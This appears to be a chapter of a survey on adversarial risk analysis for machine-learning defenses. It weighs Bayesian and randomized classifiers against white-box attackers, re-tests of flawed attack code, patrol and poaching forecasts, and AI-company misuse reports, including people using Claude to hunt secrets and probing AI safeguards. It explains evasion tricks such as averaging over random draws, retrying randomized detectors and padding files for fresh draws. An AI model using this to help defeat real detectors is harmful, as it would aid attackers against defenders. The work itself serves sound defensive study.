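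### Putting the response into the forecast

ARA researchers can reasonably reply that the first email filter failed because its 20–60–20 forecast left out the defense $d$, while their general forecast, $p_D(a \mid d)$, depends on it. If 60% of spammers are stubborn and 40% are responsive, $p_D(a \mid d)$ gives A a probability of 60% when the defender blocks only A, and a defender who uses this forecast finds the best rule.

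Banks and colleagues show that ARA with this kind of forecast gives the same answer as a game over attacker types. The step is short. To get from the types to the forecast, the defender adds up the probabilities of all types that make the same reply:

$$\sum_l p_l\,\psi_D\big(a_l^*(d),d\big) \;=\; \sum_a \psi_D(a,d) \underbrace{\sum_{l:\,a_l^*(d)=a} p_l}_{p_D(a\mid d)}.$$

The left side is the Bayesian Stackelberg objective and the right side is the ARA objective. The two approaches differ in where the types come from. Game theorists usually treat them as common knowledge, while ARA builds them from what the defender knows. So the objection to a fixed forecast applies to ACRA but not to ARA in general.

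The defender also has less to model when the attacker can see the defense. Banks and colleagues list what she has to estimate when the attacker must guess her choice, and each further level of reasoning adds three uncertain quantities: one side's utilities, its probabilities for the outcomes, and its beliefs about the other's action. If the attacker observes her rule, he doesn't have to guess her action, so she doesn't have to model those further levels. She still has to estimate his aims, his costs and what he thinks an attack will achieve.

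The computation becomes harder. With a fixed forecast, the defender can decide about each form of message separately, because her verdict on images doesn't affect how many spammers use links. Once spammers respond to her verdicts, it does, so she has to choose all of them together. For three forms, she has to compare 8 complete rules instead of making 3 separate decisions, and for 20 forms, about a million rules instead of 20 decisions.

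In general, the defender has to solve the attacker's problem once for every defense she considers. Ekin and colleagues note that even extremely simple problems of this two-layer kind are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all of them quickly as they grow. They count the simulations for the direct approach, with a single known attacker, as

$$|\mathcal{D}| \times \big(|\mathcal{A}| \times Q + P\big),$$

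where $|\mathcal{D}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible defenses and attacks, and $Q$ and $P$ are the numbers of simulations needed to estimate the attacker's and the defender's expected utility. With 1,000 candidate defenses, 55 attacks and 1,000 simulations for each estimate, this comes to 56 million. If the defender also draws 1,000 attackers from her distribution and solves each one's problem separately, the total rises to about 55 billion.

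A deterministic spam filter is a much easier case. It always gives the same verdict on a given message, so nobody needs to simulate the outcome of sending one, and the defender can reuse the verdicts for every type of spammer. For 1,000 candidate filters, 450 spam messages and 55 versions of each message, she needs about 25 million verdicts. This is practical for a naive Bayes filter, but much less so if every candidate is a neural network that she has to train first, or a version of ACRA, which simulates thousands of spammers to reach one verdict.

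Researchers have looked for ways to reduce the computation. Because each attacker type replies independently, Paruchuri and colleagues' algorithm doesn't have to list every combination of replies. With 10 types and 10 possible attacks, there would be 10 billion combinations. Ekin and colleagues use a random search instead of going through every defense. The search solves the attacker's problem for each defense it tries and visits each defense in proportion to its utility to the defender, so the defense visited most often is the estimated best one. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, also resorts to simulation, because the number of possible decisions grows exponentially as the defender adds objectives.

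For neural networks, adversarial training is an approximation that takes less computation. Each attack targets the current version of the network, so the defender never has to compare complete networks. A defender with an attacker distribution could draw a new attacker type, sometimes one that never adapts, for every batch of training examples and compute that type's reply to the current network. The training-time defense of Gallego and colleagues comes close to this, but with a narrow range of types.

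## Do randomness and Bayesian neural networks stop a white-box attacker?

A white-box attacker can keep searching until he finds an input that a fixed rule gets wrong. Two ideas from outside adversarial risk analysis might make this harder. A Bayesian neural network averages over many plausible sets of weights, so a change to the input that fools one set may fail on the others. A randomized defense draws a new rule for each input, so the attacker doesn't know which one he will face. Researchers have claimed robustness for both, and others have attacked both much more intensively than anyone has attacked ACRA.

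### The case for averaging over weights

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect robustness. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the corners are almost always black, so the training data contain almost no information about what a bright corner means. A bright corner might make one network more likely to classify the image as a 3 and another less likely. Both networks fit the data equally well, and an attacker could exploit either.

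A Bayesian network keeps both, and the proof shows that their weaknesses cancel:

1. With unlimited data and enough capacity, a network makes no errors on real images. Moving from one real image to a neighboring real image then leaves its loss at zero, so any gradient must point away from the real images, for instance toward a bright corner.
2. For every set of weights with such a gradient, another set gives the same predictions on all real images and has exactly the opposite gradient.
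3. If the prior favors neither set, both get the same probability after training, and the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big]=0.$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the training data and $L$ for the loss on image $x$. Because the gradients cancel in the average, an attacker who relies on the average gradient has no direction to follow. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) later proved this cancellation for infinitely wide networks when the real data lie in a flat subspace, in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They point out that each network in the average can still be vulnerable and that the guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks.

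A zero gradient at the starting image is weak protection, because the gradient can be nonzero at nearby images. Suppose that brightening the corner by $t$ changes one network's probability for the correct label to $0.9+0.5t-4t^2$ and another's to $0.9-0.5t-4t^2$. The average is $0.9-4t^2$, which has zero slope at $t=0$ but falls to 0.41 at $t=0.35$. An attacker who begins with a small random step gets a nonzero gradient and can follow it to lower the average.

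Real networks are finite, so their average gradients are small rather than zero. Carbone and colleagues note that these small gradients might be enough for the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the sign of each component. They therefore tested two Bayesian networks on handwritten digits, letting the attacker change each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range. They trained one with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard, and the other with variational inference, a faster approximation. Under a 15-step attack, the first network still classified 97.0% of the digits correctly, and the second 93.8%.

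Carbone and colleagues also moved every pixel up or down at random by the same 10%. This reduced the first network's accuracy to 85.0%, a larger drop than the gradient attack caused. They took this as a sign that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective, and it is also a standard symptom of a malfunctioning attack. The network's robust accuracy could be at most about 85%, regardless of the gradient attack results.

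### Errors in the attacks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind these results and found several faults, all of which weakened the attack.

As with the training-time defense, an attacker should lower the average probability of the correct label, but the code instead computed a separate loss gradient for each set of weights and averaged those. Suppose there are two possible labels, and three networks that are equally sensitive to changes in the input give the correct one probabilities of 90%, 90% and 1%. The third network is already fooled, so the attacker should focus on the other two. The third network contributes about 5% of the total gradient in the correct calculation, but 83% when the loss gradients are averaged, because the usual loss grows fastest where the network is most wrong.

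The code also applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Standard attack software is designed to take raw scores and apply softmax itself, but a Bayesian network has to convert its scores first to average the probabilities. With ten digits, the second softmax gives the correct label a probability of 23% if the first gave it 100%, and 9% if the first gave a wrong label 100%, so the attack gets similar values whether it fails or succeeds.

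Finally, some raw scores were so large that numerical overflow set the gradients to zero for many images. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered digits in the re-test | Originally reported under attack | Re-test under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.9% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
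| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrections don't account for the whole drop, because the re-test also used a stronger attack. The original attack used 15 steps and a limit of 10% of the brightness range, while the re-test used 40 steps and a limit of 30%, which is standard for these digits. Feng and colleagues present both sets of results as if they came from a 40-step attack.

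Comparing Bayesian networks with ordinary ones under the same attack is a fairer test. Feng and colleagues did this with new networks, and averaging over weights made no useful difference. Under attack, a Bayesian network using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had 0.6% accuracy on digits and 6.7% on small pictures of clothing, compared with 1.1% and 8.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-10, three Bayesian methods that need less computation scored between 4.2% and 5.3%, and an ordinary network scored 4.7%.

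The evidence is less clear for smaller changes. At the 10% limit, Bortolussi and colleagues report 86.4% accuracy on digits for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for ordinary training. But their attack formula still averages gradients, which handicaps the attacker only against the Bayesian networks. They found a similar advantage under an attack that only queries the network, but it estimates gradients from the network's answers and so can get stuck at the same local maximum. Feng and colleagues found no marked Bayesian advantage at smaller limits, where accuracy depended heavily on training settings and random seeds. They accept the theorem about the infinite limit. They could test Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on networks with about 100,000 parameters.

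They also re-tested a Bayesian network trained with an extra penalty meant to make it robust. The original attack had targeted one randomly drawn set of weights instead of the average. After they fixed this and the double softmax, accuracy under a one-step attack fell from 44% to 24%. It is unclear whether the attacker in Gallego Alcalá's tests of the training-time defense targeted the average, so those tests might have the same problem.

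### Uncertainty as an alarm

Even if a Bayesian network misclassifies an altered image, its uncertainty might still be high. A defender could then reject any input with high uncertainty.

To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images and rejected those with the most uncertain predictions. They averaged the network's accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection would score 50%, and a detector that rejected all the unaltered images first would score 12.5%.

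On digits, the three Bayesian methods that take less compute scored between 25% and 39% against an attack that only aimed to change the prediction. They did worse than chance because an attack that continues after the label changes can make the network confident in the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues then added a second stage of 40 steps to lower the network's uncertainty. Two of the three scores fell, to 18% and 20%, but the third rose from 25% to 27%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on digits but only 41% on the clothing pictures.

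An earlier paper had reported success at detecting altered photographs of cats and dogs this way. Feng and colleagues traced this partly to a coding error that affected its comparison images, which had random noise added. Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 255, but the code reduced every value above 1 to 1, which made the noisy images nearly identical and misleadingly easy for the network to accept. Once Feng and colleagues fixed the errors, detection was no better than chance.

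### Attacks from the group behind ACRA

Arce and colleagues, whose gradient-based attacks came up earlier as the closest thing to a test of the training-time defense, treat the problem more generally. Their first attack targets any number that the defender computes by averaging over her uncertainty. If $\mu(x')$ is that number for an altered input $x'$ and $G^*$ is the value the attacker wants, he minimizes $(\mu(x')-G^*)^2$. The gradient is

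$$2\,\big(\mu(x')-G^*\big)\,\nabla\mu(x').$$

The attacker has to estimate both factors from random draws of the weights. Using separate draws for each factor keeps the estimate of their product unbiased. He only needs to sample from the model's predictions, so he can do this even though nobody can calculate the exact distribution over weights.

In one example, a rating agency uses a small Bayesian network to predict a wine's quality from 11 measurements, and a winery reports slightly false values. A change of size 0.5 is enough to raise the wine's estimated value from 1.4 to the winery's target of 3.

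The second attack reshapes the whole distribution of predictions. The winery could raise the predicted probability that a wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to over 90% with a change of size 0.7. Arce and colleagues also attacked a network trained on digits, whose predictions should be confident for digits and uncertain for letters. Making its predictions confident for letters was harder than making them uncertain for digits, which was easy, but changes of size 0.5 nearly erased the difference.

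Arce and colleagues also tested gray-box attackers on the wine example, where the estimated value starts about 1.6 below the target. An attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as a white-box attacker. One with a third of the training data ended up 0.73 from the target on average. An attacker who knew only the seven most informative measurements ended up 0.43 away, and one who knew only the seven least informative ended up 1.36 away, only a little closer than the starting value.

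Secrecy helped more in a simple regression with two input variables. The attacker had different data from the same source and assumed a different prior. Small attacks on the prediction worked about as well as before, but larger ones fell well short of the white-box result, and attacks on the uncertainty failed at every strength. Arce and colleagues see this as a sign that security through obscurity could help. But they also describe how an attacker who doesn't know the model can assign probabilities to several models the defender might be using, attack their average, and update the probabilities whenever he sees the real model's outputs. He then has a distribution over defenders, much as an ARA defender has one over attackers.

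In all of these experiments, the uncertainty is about a model's weights, not about the attacker, so the results apply to ACRA only by analogy. In both cases, the defender averages over a distribution and the attacker can compute the same average.

### Tossing a coin between two detectors

The Bayesian networks above give nearly the same output each time because they average many draws. A defender can instead make a single draw and act on it.

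Suppose she has two malware detectors but can afford to run only one on each file. Detector 1 catches only attack A, and detector 2 catches only attack B. If the attacker knows which one she runs, he uses the other attack and she catches nothing. If she runs detector 1 with probability $q$ and the attacker knows $q$ but not the draw, he picks the attack that is more likely to pass, and she catches a share

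$$\min(q,\,1-q).$$

This is largest at $q=\tfrac12$, so she catches half of the attacks by flipping a fair coin. Publishing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker, because no choice of attack succeeds more than half the time against a fair coin.

An attacker distribution can improve on the coin. Suppose a share $s$ of attackers always use attack A, while the rest respond to $q$. For $q$ of at least one half, the defender catches

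$$s\,q+(1-s)(1-q).$$

If 70% of attackers always use A, she should always run detector 1 and catch 70%. If only 30% do, always running detector 1 would catch 30%, so she should toss the coin. The forecast changes her decision only when more than half of the attackers always use the same attack.

Choosing between the detectors with a fair coin can also be a mistake. Suppose attack A does 1 unit of harm and attack B does 3. If the defender flips a fair coin, the attacker uses B and does 1.5 units of expected harm. If the defender always runs detector 2, the attacker has to use A and does 1 unit. The best mixture runs detector 2 three quarters of the time, so that either attack does 0.75 units of expected harm.

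All these gains depend on the defender being unable to run both detectors. If she could, she would catch everything without randomness. Classifiers face a similar constraint when an attacker can send exactly the same input as an honest user, because they have to classify both the same way. But this doesn't guarantee that randomizing helps. In the earlier example with three forms of email, delivering everything already achieved the minimax value, so no random rule could improve on it.

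In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) studied attackers who first try to learn a randomized classifier by querying it. In their models, the defender's best policy tended to be extreme. She should choose among her classifiers with equal probability against targeted attacks, even if some are less accurate, but should usually not randomize at all against indiscriminate attacks.

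### Mixtures of classifiers

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved a more general result in favor of mixing. Their attacker incurs a small penalty for each input he alters, or for the distance he moves it, so he alters only inputs that he can push across the classifier's boundary. The defender's best reply is to change how she classifies the strip near the boundary that those inputs came from. The attacker then has a new best attack, so no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best replies to each other.

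It follows that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst case. The defender can build one by finding the best attack on her classifier, training the best classifier against that attack, and choosing randomly between the two classifiers. Attacks that work well against one tend to fail against the other. In an example from Pinot and colleagues, an attacker can succeed on 8 points against the original classifier and 7 after adversarial training, but only 6.5 on average against an even mixture. Two of the original eight attacks still always work, while the other six and three new ones each work half the time.

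In the theorem, the worst case is the error rate minus a penalty on the attacker for altering inputs, so a mixture can improve this measure without lowering the error rate. If there is no penalty, a fixed classifier can already be the best response to the attack, and Pinot and colleagues give an example.

They also tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10, using an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. The attacker knew these probabilities and attacked the exact average over the two networks. Compared with the adversarially trained network alone, the mixture raised accuracy under attack from 42% to 55% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 83% to 80%.

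*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) identifies pitfalls in testing mixtures with an adaptive version of the many-step gradient attack, the kind Pinot and colleagues used. Such an attack can fail when the two networks' gradients point in opposite directions and cancel, as in the Bayesian theorem. It then makes no progress, although continuing in either direction might fool one of the networks and succeed whenever the defender draws it. The paper's alternative attack takes the networks one at a time, looks for a change that fools the current one, and keeps that change if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise. The 55% is therefore best read as an upper bound.

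Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomize too. If $\mu$ is the defender's distribution over classifiers $h$ and $Q$ is a distribution of altered inputs that the attacker can produce, they show that

$$\inf_\mu \sup_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(h,x,y)\big] \;=\; \sup_Q \inf_\mu \; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(h,x,y)\big].$$

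On the left side, the attacker sees the defender's mixture before acting, and on the right side, the defender sees the attacker's mixture before acting. Since the two sides are equal, a defender with the best mixture loses nothing by revealing it. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) uses this result to show that a similar game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Meunier and colleagues give algorithms for approximating the best mixture.

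The right-hand side of the equation can also be read as a Bayesian defender picking the classifier that is best on average against a known distribution of attacks, as ACRA does with its forecast. But the equation's distribution is a least favorable prior, not a forecast of real attackers.

### Random changes to the input

A defense can also keep one classifier and randomly alter its input. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) introduced the defense that randomly resizes and repositions each image. Its original tests included attackers who ignored the random step and attackers who computed gradients for one fixed arrangement. Against one attack that ignored the random step, the defended networks scored between 97% and 99%. Athalye and his coauthors later reduced the defense to 0% accuracy by averaging over the random arrangements, which shows how much the earlier scores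 depended on attackers not doing this.

*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) applies randomness both when training a model and when using it. In experiments on spam filtering and intrusion detection, this made random forests, which already contain some randomness, more robust. But Yang's example of an attacker is a spammer who guesses which features the filter uses, and randomness naturally helps more against someone who has to guess than against someone who can see the model.

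Adding random noise to the input can give a real guarantee. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) proves bounds for noise from the exponential family, a class that includes the normal distribution. The normal case shows the idea. Suppose the defender adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, and the attacker moves the image by a total distance $d$. The probability of any given verdict can then change by at most

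$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is a quarter of $\sigma$, this is about 10 percentage points. A classifier that labels the noisy original correctly 80% of the time will still be right at least 70% of the time after any such attack.

This bound holds even if the attacker knows everything except the random draw. The noise works by blurring away small differences between images, so the defense doesn't depend on surprising him. The defender could classify many noisy copies of an image and take a majority vote, which would make the result almost deterministic and, in this example, almost always correct. More noise protects against larger changes but hides more of the image. According to Feng and colleagues, methods with proven guarantees cover much smaller changes than the usual tests allow.

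### Retries and secrets

All the results so far give the attacker one try. If a defense catches each try with probability $c$ and makes a fresh draw every time, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries gets through is

$$1-c^n.$$

With the fair coin and two detectors, at least one of five tries succeeds with probability 31/32, or about 0.97. Even a defense that catches 99% of tries has a 63% chance of letting at least one of 100 through.

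The defender might instead toss the coin once and keep the result secret. But if the attacker's first try fails, he knows which detector is running and switches to the other attack.

| Defense | Through within 1 try | Within 2 tries | Within 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known detector | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Secret detector, chosen once | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| New coin toss for each try | 50% | 75% | 97% |

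A secret choice of detector takes longer to discover when there are more detectors to choose from. Suppose there are 100 detectors, and each of 100 attacks gets past a different one and no other. If the defender secretly picks one detector and keeps it, the attacker needs about 50 tries on average to find the attack that works, which then works every time. If the defender picks a new detector at random for each file, the attacker needs 100 tries on average for every success.

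The defender could also compute the draw from the file's contents and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same file always gives the same result. But an attacker can get a new draw by adding a meaningless byte to the file.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy under attack can also differ in how well they withstand retries. Suppose a deterministic classifier and a random one both score 50%. The deterministic one might fail on half of the images and classify the rest correctly, however often the attacker retries. The random one might be right half the time on every image. If the attacker needs only one success per image, five tries leave the deterministic classifier's accuracy at 50% but reduce the random one's to 3%. In the mixture that Pinot and colleagues tested, an altered image that fools only the second network succeeds 20% of the time, but would succeed at least once in five tries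 67% of the time.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* therefore advises designers of white-box defenses to avoid randomness where possible, also because deterministic defenses are easier to test. In the two-detector example, randomness still helps against a single try, because neither detector stops a white-box attacker by itself and the defender can't run both.

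Randomness is more useful when the attacker loses something with each failed try. A white-box attacker facing a fixed, beatable detector never has to fail, because he can check his file in advance. A random defense that catches each try with probability $c$ makes him fail an average of $c/(1-c)$ times before each success. That is once for the fair coin and 99 times for a defense that catches 99% of tries. If the defender closes his account after every failure and a new account costs €10, he pays an average of €10 per success against the coin and €990 against the 99% defense.

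## Are real attackers as informed as the worst case assumes?

Few people outside a defender's own staff are likely to know as much as a white-box attacker does. Rios Insua and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most common case in security, but they add that an attacker who moves second has time to watch the system and learn about it. There is little evidence on how much real attackers learn, and most of it concerns attackers who were caught.

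### What attackers do to deployed classifiers

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They also studied data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot websites that imitate real ones. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found evasion tricks known for decades.

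This sample probably leaves out the best-informed attackers. An attacker who can compute the detector's output has good reason to push their page well past the threshold, where the detector confidently classifies it as harmless and no expert looks at it. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it relies on Apruzzese's work for this claim, so it adds little evidence.

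An attacker can also adapt without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who tries random changes, keeps whichever works best, and repeats the process from there. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, which suggests that the winners needed fewer queries because they took more time. Research papers usually count queries but not human labor, so they can be wrong about which attacks take the least effort.

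### Less knowledge, more freedom

Real attackers may know less than a white-box attacker, but they face fewer restrictions. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes to an input, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with a worse picture. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

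Gilmer and colleagues tried a similarly crude attack on the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken that network within the usual limit on pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and drew a line across each digit at a random angle. They found an error after a median of 6 queries, without needing any knowledge of the network.

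So a defense can pass a white-box test and still fail against someone who knows nothing about it, if real attackers have no reason to stick to the changes the test allows. Even a defender who wants a worst-case guarantee can avoid this mistake by using what she knows about her attackers to decide which changes the guarantee should cover.

### Patrols at airports, stations and ports

The best field evidence on attacker distributions comes from physical security. From August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols with ARMOR, a system based on the Bayesian Stackelberg games of Paruchuri and colleagues. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that the police kept using it for ten years.

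Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) explain in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that ARMOR's attacker types have different aims but all know the probabilities behind the schedule. Local television and newspapers covered the system, and Taylor (2010) writes that knowing about it "does not reduce its effectiveness".

By January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints that ARMOR scheduled. They detected 30 drug offenses in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. Jain and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the number of checkpoints varied. Taylor reports that the police went from one checkpoint a day to several after their budget grew, which could explain much of the increase. The model also describes terrorists, rather than people carrying drugs. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints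 or how many attackers the patrols deterred.

In simulations, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six units placed uniformly at random gave −1.47. But the simulated attackers had exactly the aims assumed in the model, so the result's reliability depends on how accurate those assumptions are.

Fare evasion is common enough to measure. Perrault and colleagues report that in a 21-day trial on the Los Angeles rail system in 2013, game-theoretic patrols caught significantly more evaders than the usual patrols. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The version in the trial allowed for such interruptions, so a better model of the evaders can't explain all of the improvement. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), however, attributes better results in these trials to modelling the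 evaders as imperfectly rational.

Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) used an imperfectly rational attacker for US Coast Guard patrols. In their quantal response model, an attacker who expects utility $U_i$ from target $i$ chooses it with probability

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker picks a target at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, he gets closer to always picking the best one. With $\lambda=1$ and two targets worth 2 and 1 to him, he picks the better one 73% of the time. Shieh and colleagues found that schedules based on this model performed better under real-world uncertainties than schedules based on a perfectly rational attacker. A defender who plans for a perfectly rational attacker may leave the second-best target exposed because she is certain he won't choose it.

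### Forecasting poachers

Wildlife rangers can check forecasts of poaching because poachers leave snares behind. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses past patrol records to predict where poachers will probably strike and to plan patrols. Its first models of poachers' choices were only partly successful on data from a Ugandan park, according to Perrault and colleagues. Later models did better. In an eight-month test of 27 areas there, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometer where the predicted threat was high as where it was low.

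Xu, Gholami and colleagues (*Stay Ahead of Poachers*, 2019) tested the forecasts in another Ugandan park and in a Cambodian wildlife sanctuary. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and didn't tell the rangers which ones the model had rated as risky. The table combines two trials in each country. The areas consist of squares one kilometer across, and a square counts once however many snares it contains.

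| Predicted risk | Uganda: squares with poaching | Uganda: finds per 100 km | Cambodia: squares with poaching | Cambodia: finds per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 8.6 | 21 of 64 (33%) | 12.0 |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 10.4 | 7 of 65 (11%) | 3.9 |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | 5.2 | None | 0 |

The Cambodian result is clear because rangers covered nearly the same distance in each risk group. In Uganda, they walked about twice as far in each high-risk square as in the others, perhaps because they had their own suspicions. Per kilometer, they found slightly more in the medium-risk squares than in the high-risk ones. That measure is biased against heavily patrolled squares, since a second snare in the same square isn't counted, but it still makes the Ugandan result less convincing.

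Two other results look more impressive but are weaker evidence. Rangers in Cambodia removed over 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month, but the sanctuary had more than doubled its staff since 2016. Xu and colleagues also report that allowing for uncertainty in the forecast raises detection by 30% on average, but they compared two patrol plans on the objective that one of them maximizes, so that plan was almost certain to score higher.

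These trials show that a defender can predict the behavior of attackers who don't know her plans. The trials lasted a few months at most and didn't test whether the predictions stay accurate once poachers notice the new patrols and move their snares.

### The attackers nobody catches

Ranger records are biased because rangers find more poaching where they look harder. A snare proves that a poacher was there, but an empty record may only mean that the rangers missed a snare. Xu and colleagues deal with this by removing "no poaching" records for squares with little patrolling from part of their training data.

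AI companies that publish cases of misuse face the same problem, and they have no obvious equivalent of kilometers patrolled. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups that added AI to their existing methods, including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia. Some used several companies' models, and one influence operation returned after OpenAI disrupted it. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again describes people who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. When someone spreads their work over several services, each company sees only part of it.

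Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors. Anthropic states that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards, which is direct evidence of adaptation. But the company chose its most notable and novel cases and says they "aren't typical misuse".

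Published cases are therefore biased in two directions. Companies prefer to write about sophisticated misusers, which makes them look more common than they are, but such people are also harder to catch, which makes them look rarer. The second bias affects even a complete list of detected cases. If attacker type $l$ makes up a share $p_l$ of all attackers and the company catches a fraction $c_l$ of that type, its share of the caught attackers is

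$$\frac{p_l\,c_l}{\sum_j p_j\,c_j}.$$

Suppose that 5% of misusers are skilled, and that the company catches 5% of them and 50% of the rest. Skilled misusers then make up only about 0.5% of the cases on file. A defender who fits her attacker distribution to those cases will underestimate their share almost tenfold, and collecting more cases in the same way won't help. She needs a separate estimate of $c_l$. She could get one by hiring testers to misuse the system without warning the staff who monitor it, although this would only measure how often she catches people who behave like her testers.

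### How knowledge spreads

A defender can keep her defense private only while she runs it on her own machines. If she releases a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has white-box access to the safeguards trained into the model, and she can't take the copies back. Even if she doesn't release the weights, an employee can leak the defense, or an attacker can learn about it through queries.

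Attackers don't all have to do this work themselves. The security company Doppel noticed identical evasion tactics on unrelated phishing sites and traced them to a kit that anyone could download from the code-sharing site GitHub. Doppel sells protection against such sites, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, but a shared kit is a simple explanation for the identical tactics.

Copying makes the rare expert much more important than his share of the population suggests. Suppose that only one spammer in 10,000 can work out how to beat a filter, and that 50,000 are trying independently. The probability that at least one succeeds is

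$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50{,}000}\approx 99\%.$$

If a skilled spammer posts his method, other spammers can use it without having his skill. A defender who treats spammers as independent draws from a fixed distribution will expect about five of them to beat her filter, but she may suddenly face 50,000 who can.

A defender can slow an attacker's learning. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone the first time he uploads a prohibited image, which would leave him few queries. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's layered spam defense, in which the first layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The final verdict depends on several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to his message affected the result.

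### Do AI agents make adaptation cheap?

Most attackers in past incidents may have used simple methods because better ones cost too much. If an attacker's chance of success is $s_0$ with his usual method and $s_1$ after he adapts, success is worth $V$ to him and adapting costs $C$, he should adapt when

$$(s_1-s_0)\,V>C.$$

Suppose adapting raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 50%. If he has to pay an expert €500 to do it, adapting is worthwhile only when success would earn him more than about €1,100. If an AI agent can do the same work for €20, the threshold falls to about €44. Attackers who would earn between these two amounts would start to adapt, although none of them appears as an adaptive attacker in the old data.

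The 2026 evidence points in this direction but doesn't measure the effect. Anthropic concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026) covers one case involving more apps than a small group could probably have searched by hand. But searching apps for secrets is different from getting past a classifier designed to block attacks, and several of the groups that Anthropic describes were probably skilled already.

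AI agents seem well suited to searching for a change that gets past a defense, because the work is repetitive and has a clear measure of success. But no one appears to have published a controlled test of whether agents help novices get past a defense that would otherwise stop them. Such a test could give novices a day to beat the same classifier, half of them with an agent and half without. Until someone runs one, a defender should be wary of attacker distributions based on incidents from before capable agents existed.

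She can keep her distribution accurate for longer by modelling attackers' goals and the cost of each step, instead of how often they used each method in the past. When agents get cheaper, she can lower $C$ and recalculate. Some costs should change less, such as the costs of opening a new account after a ban or collecting stolen money without getting caught.

### How much weight the worst case deserves

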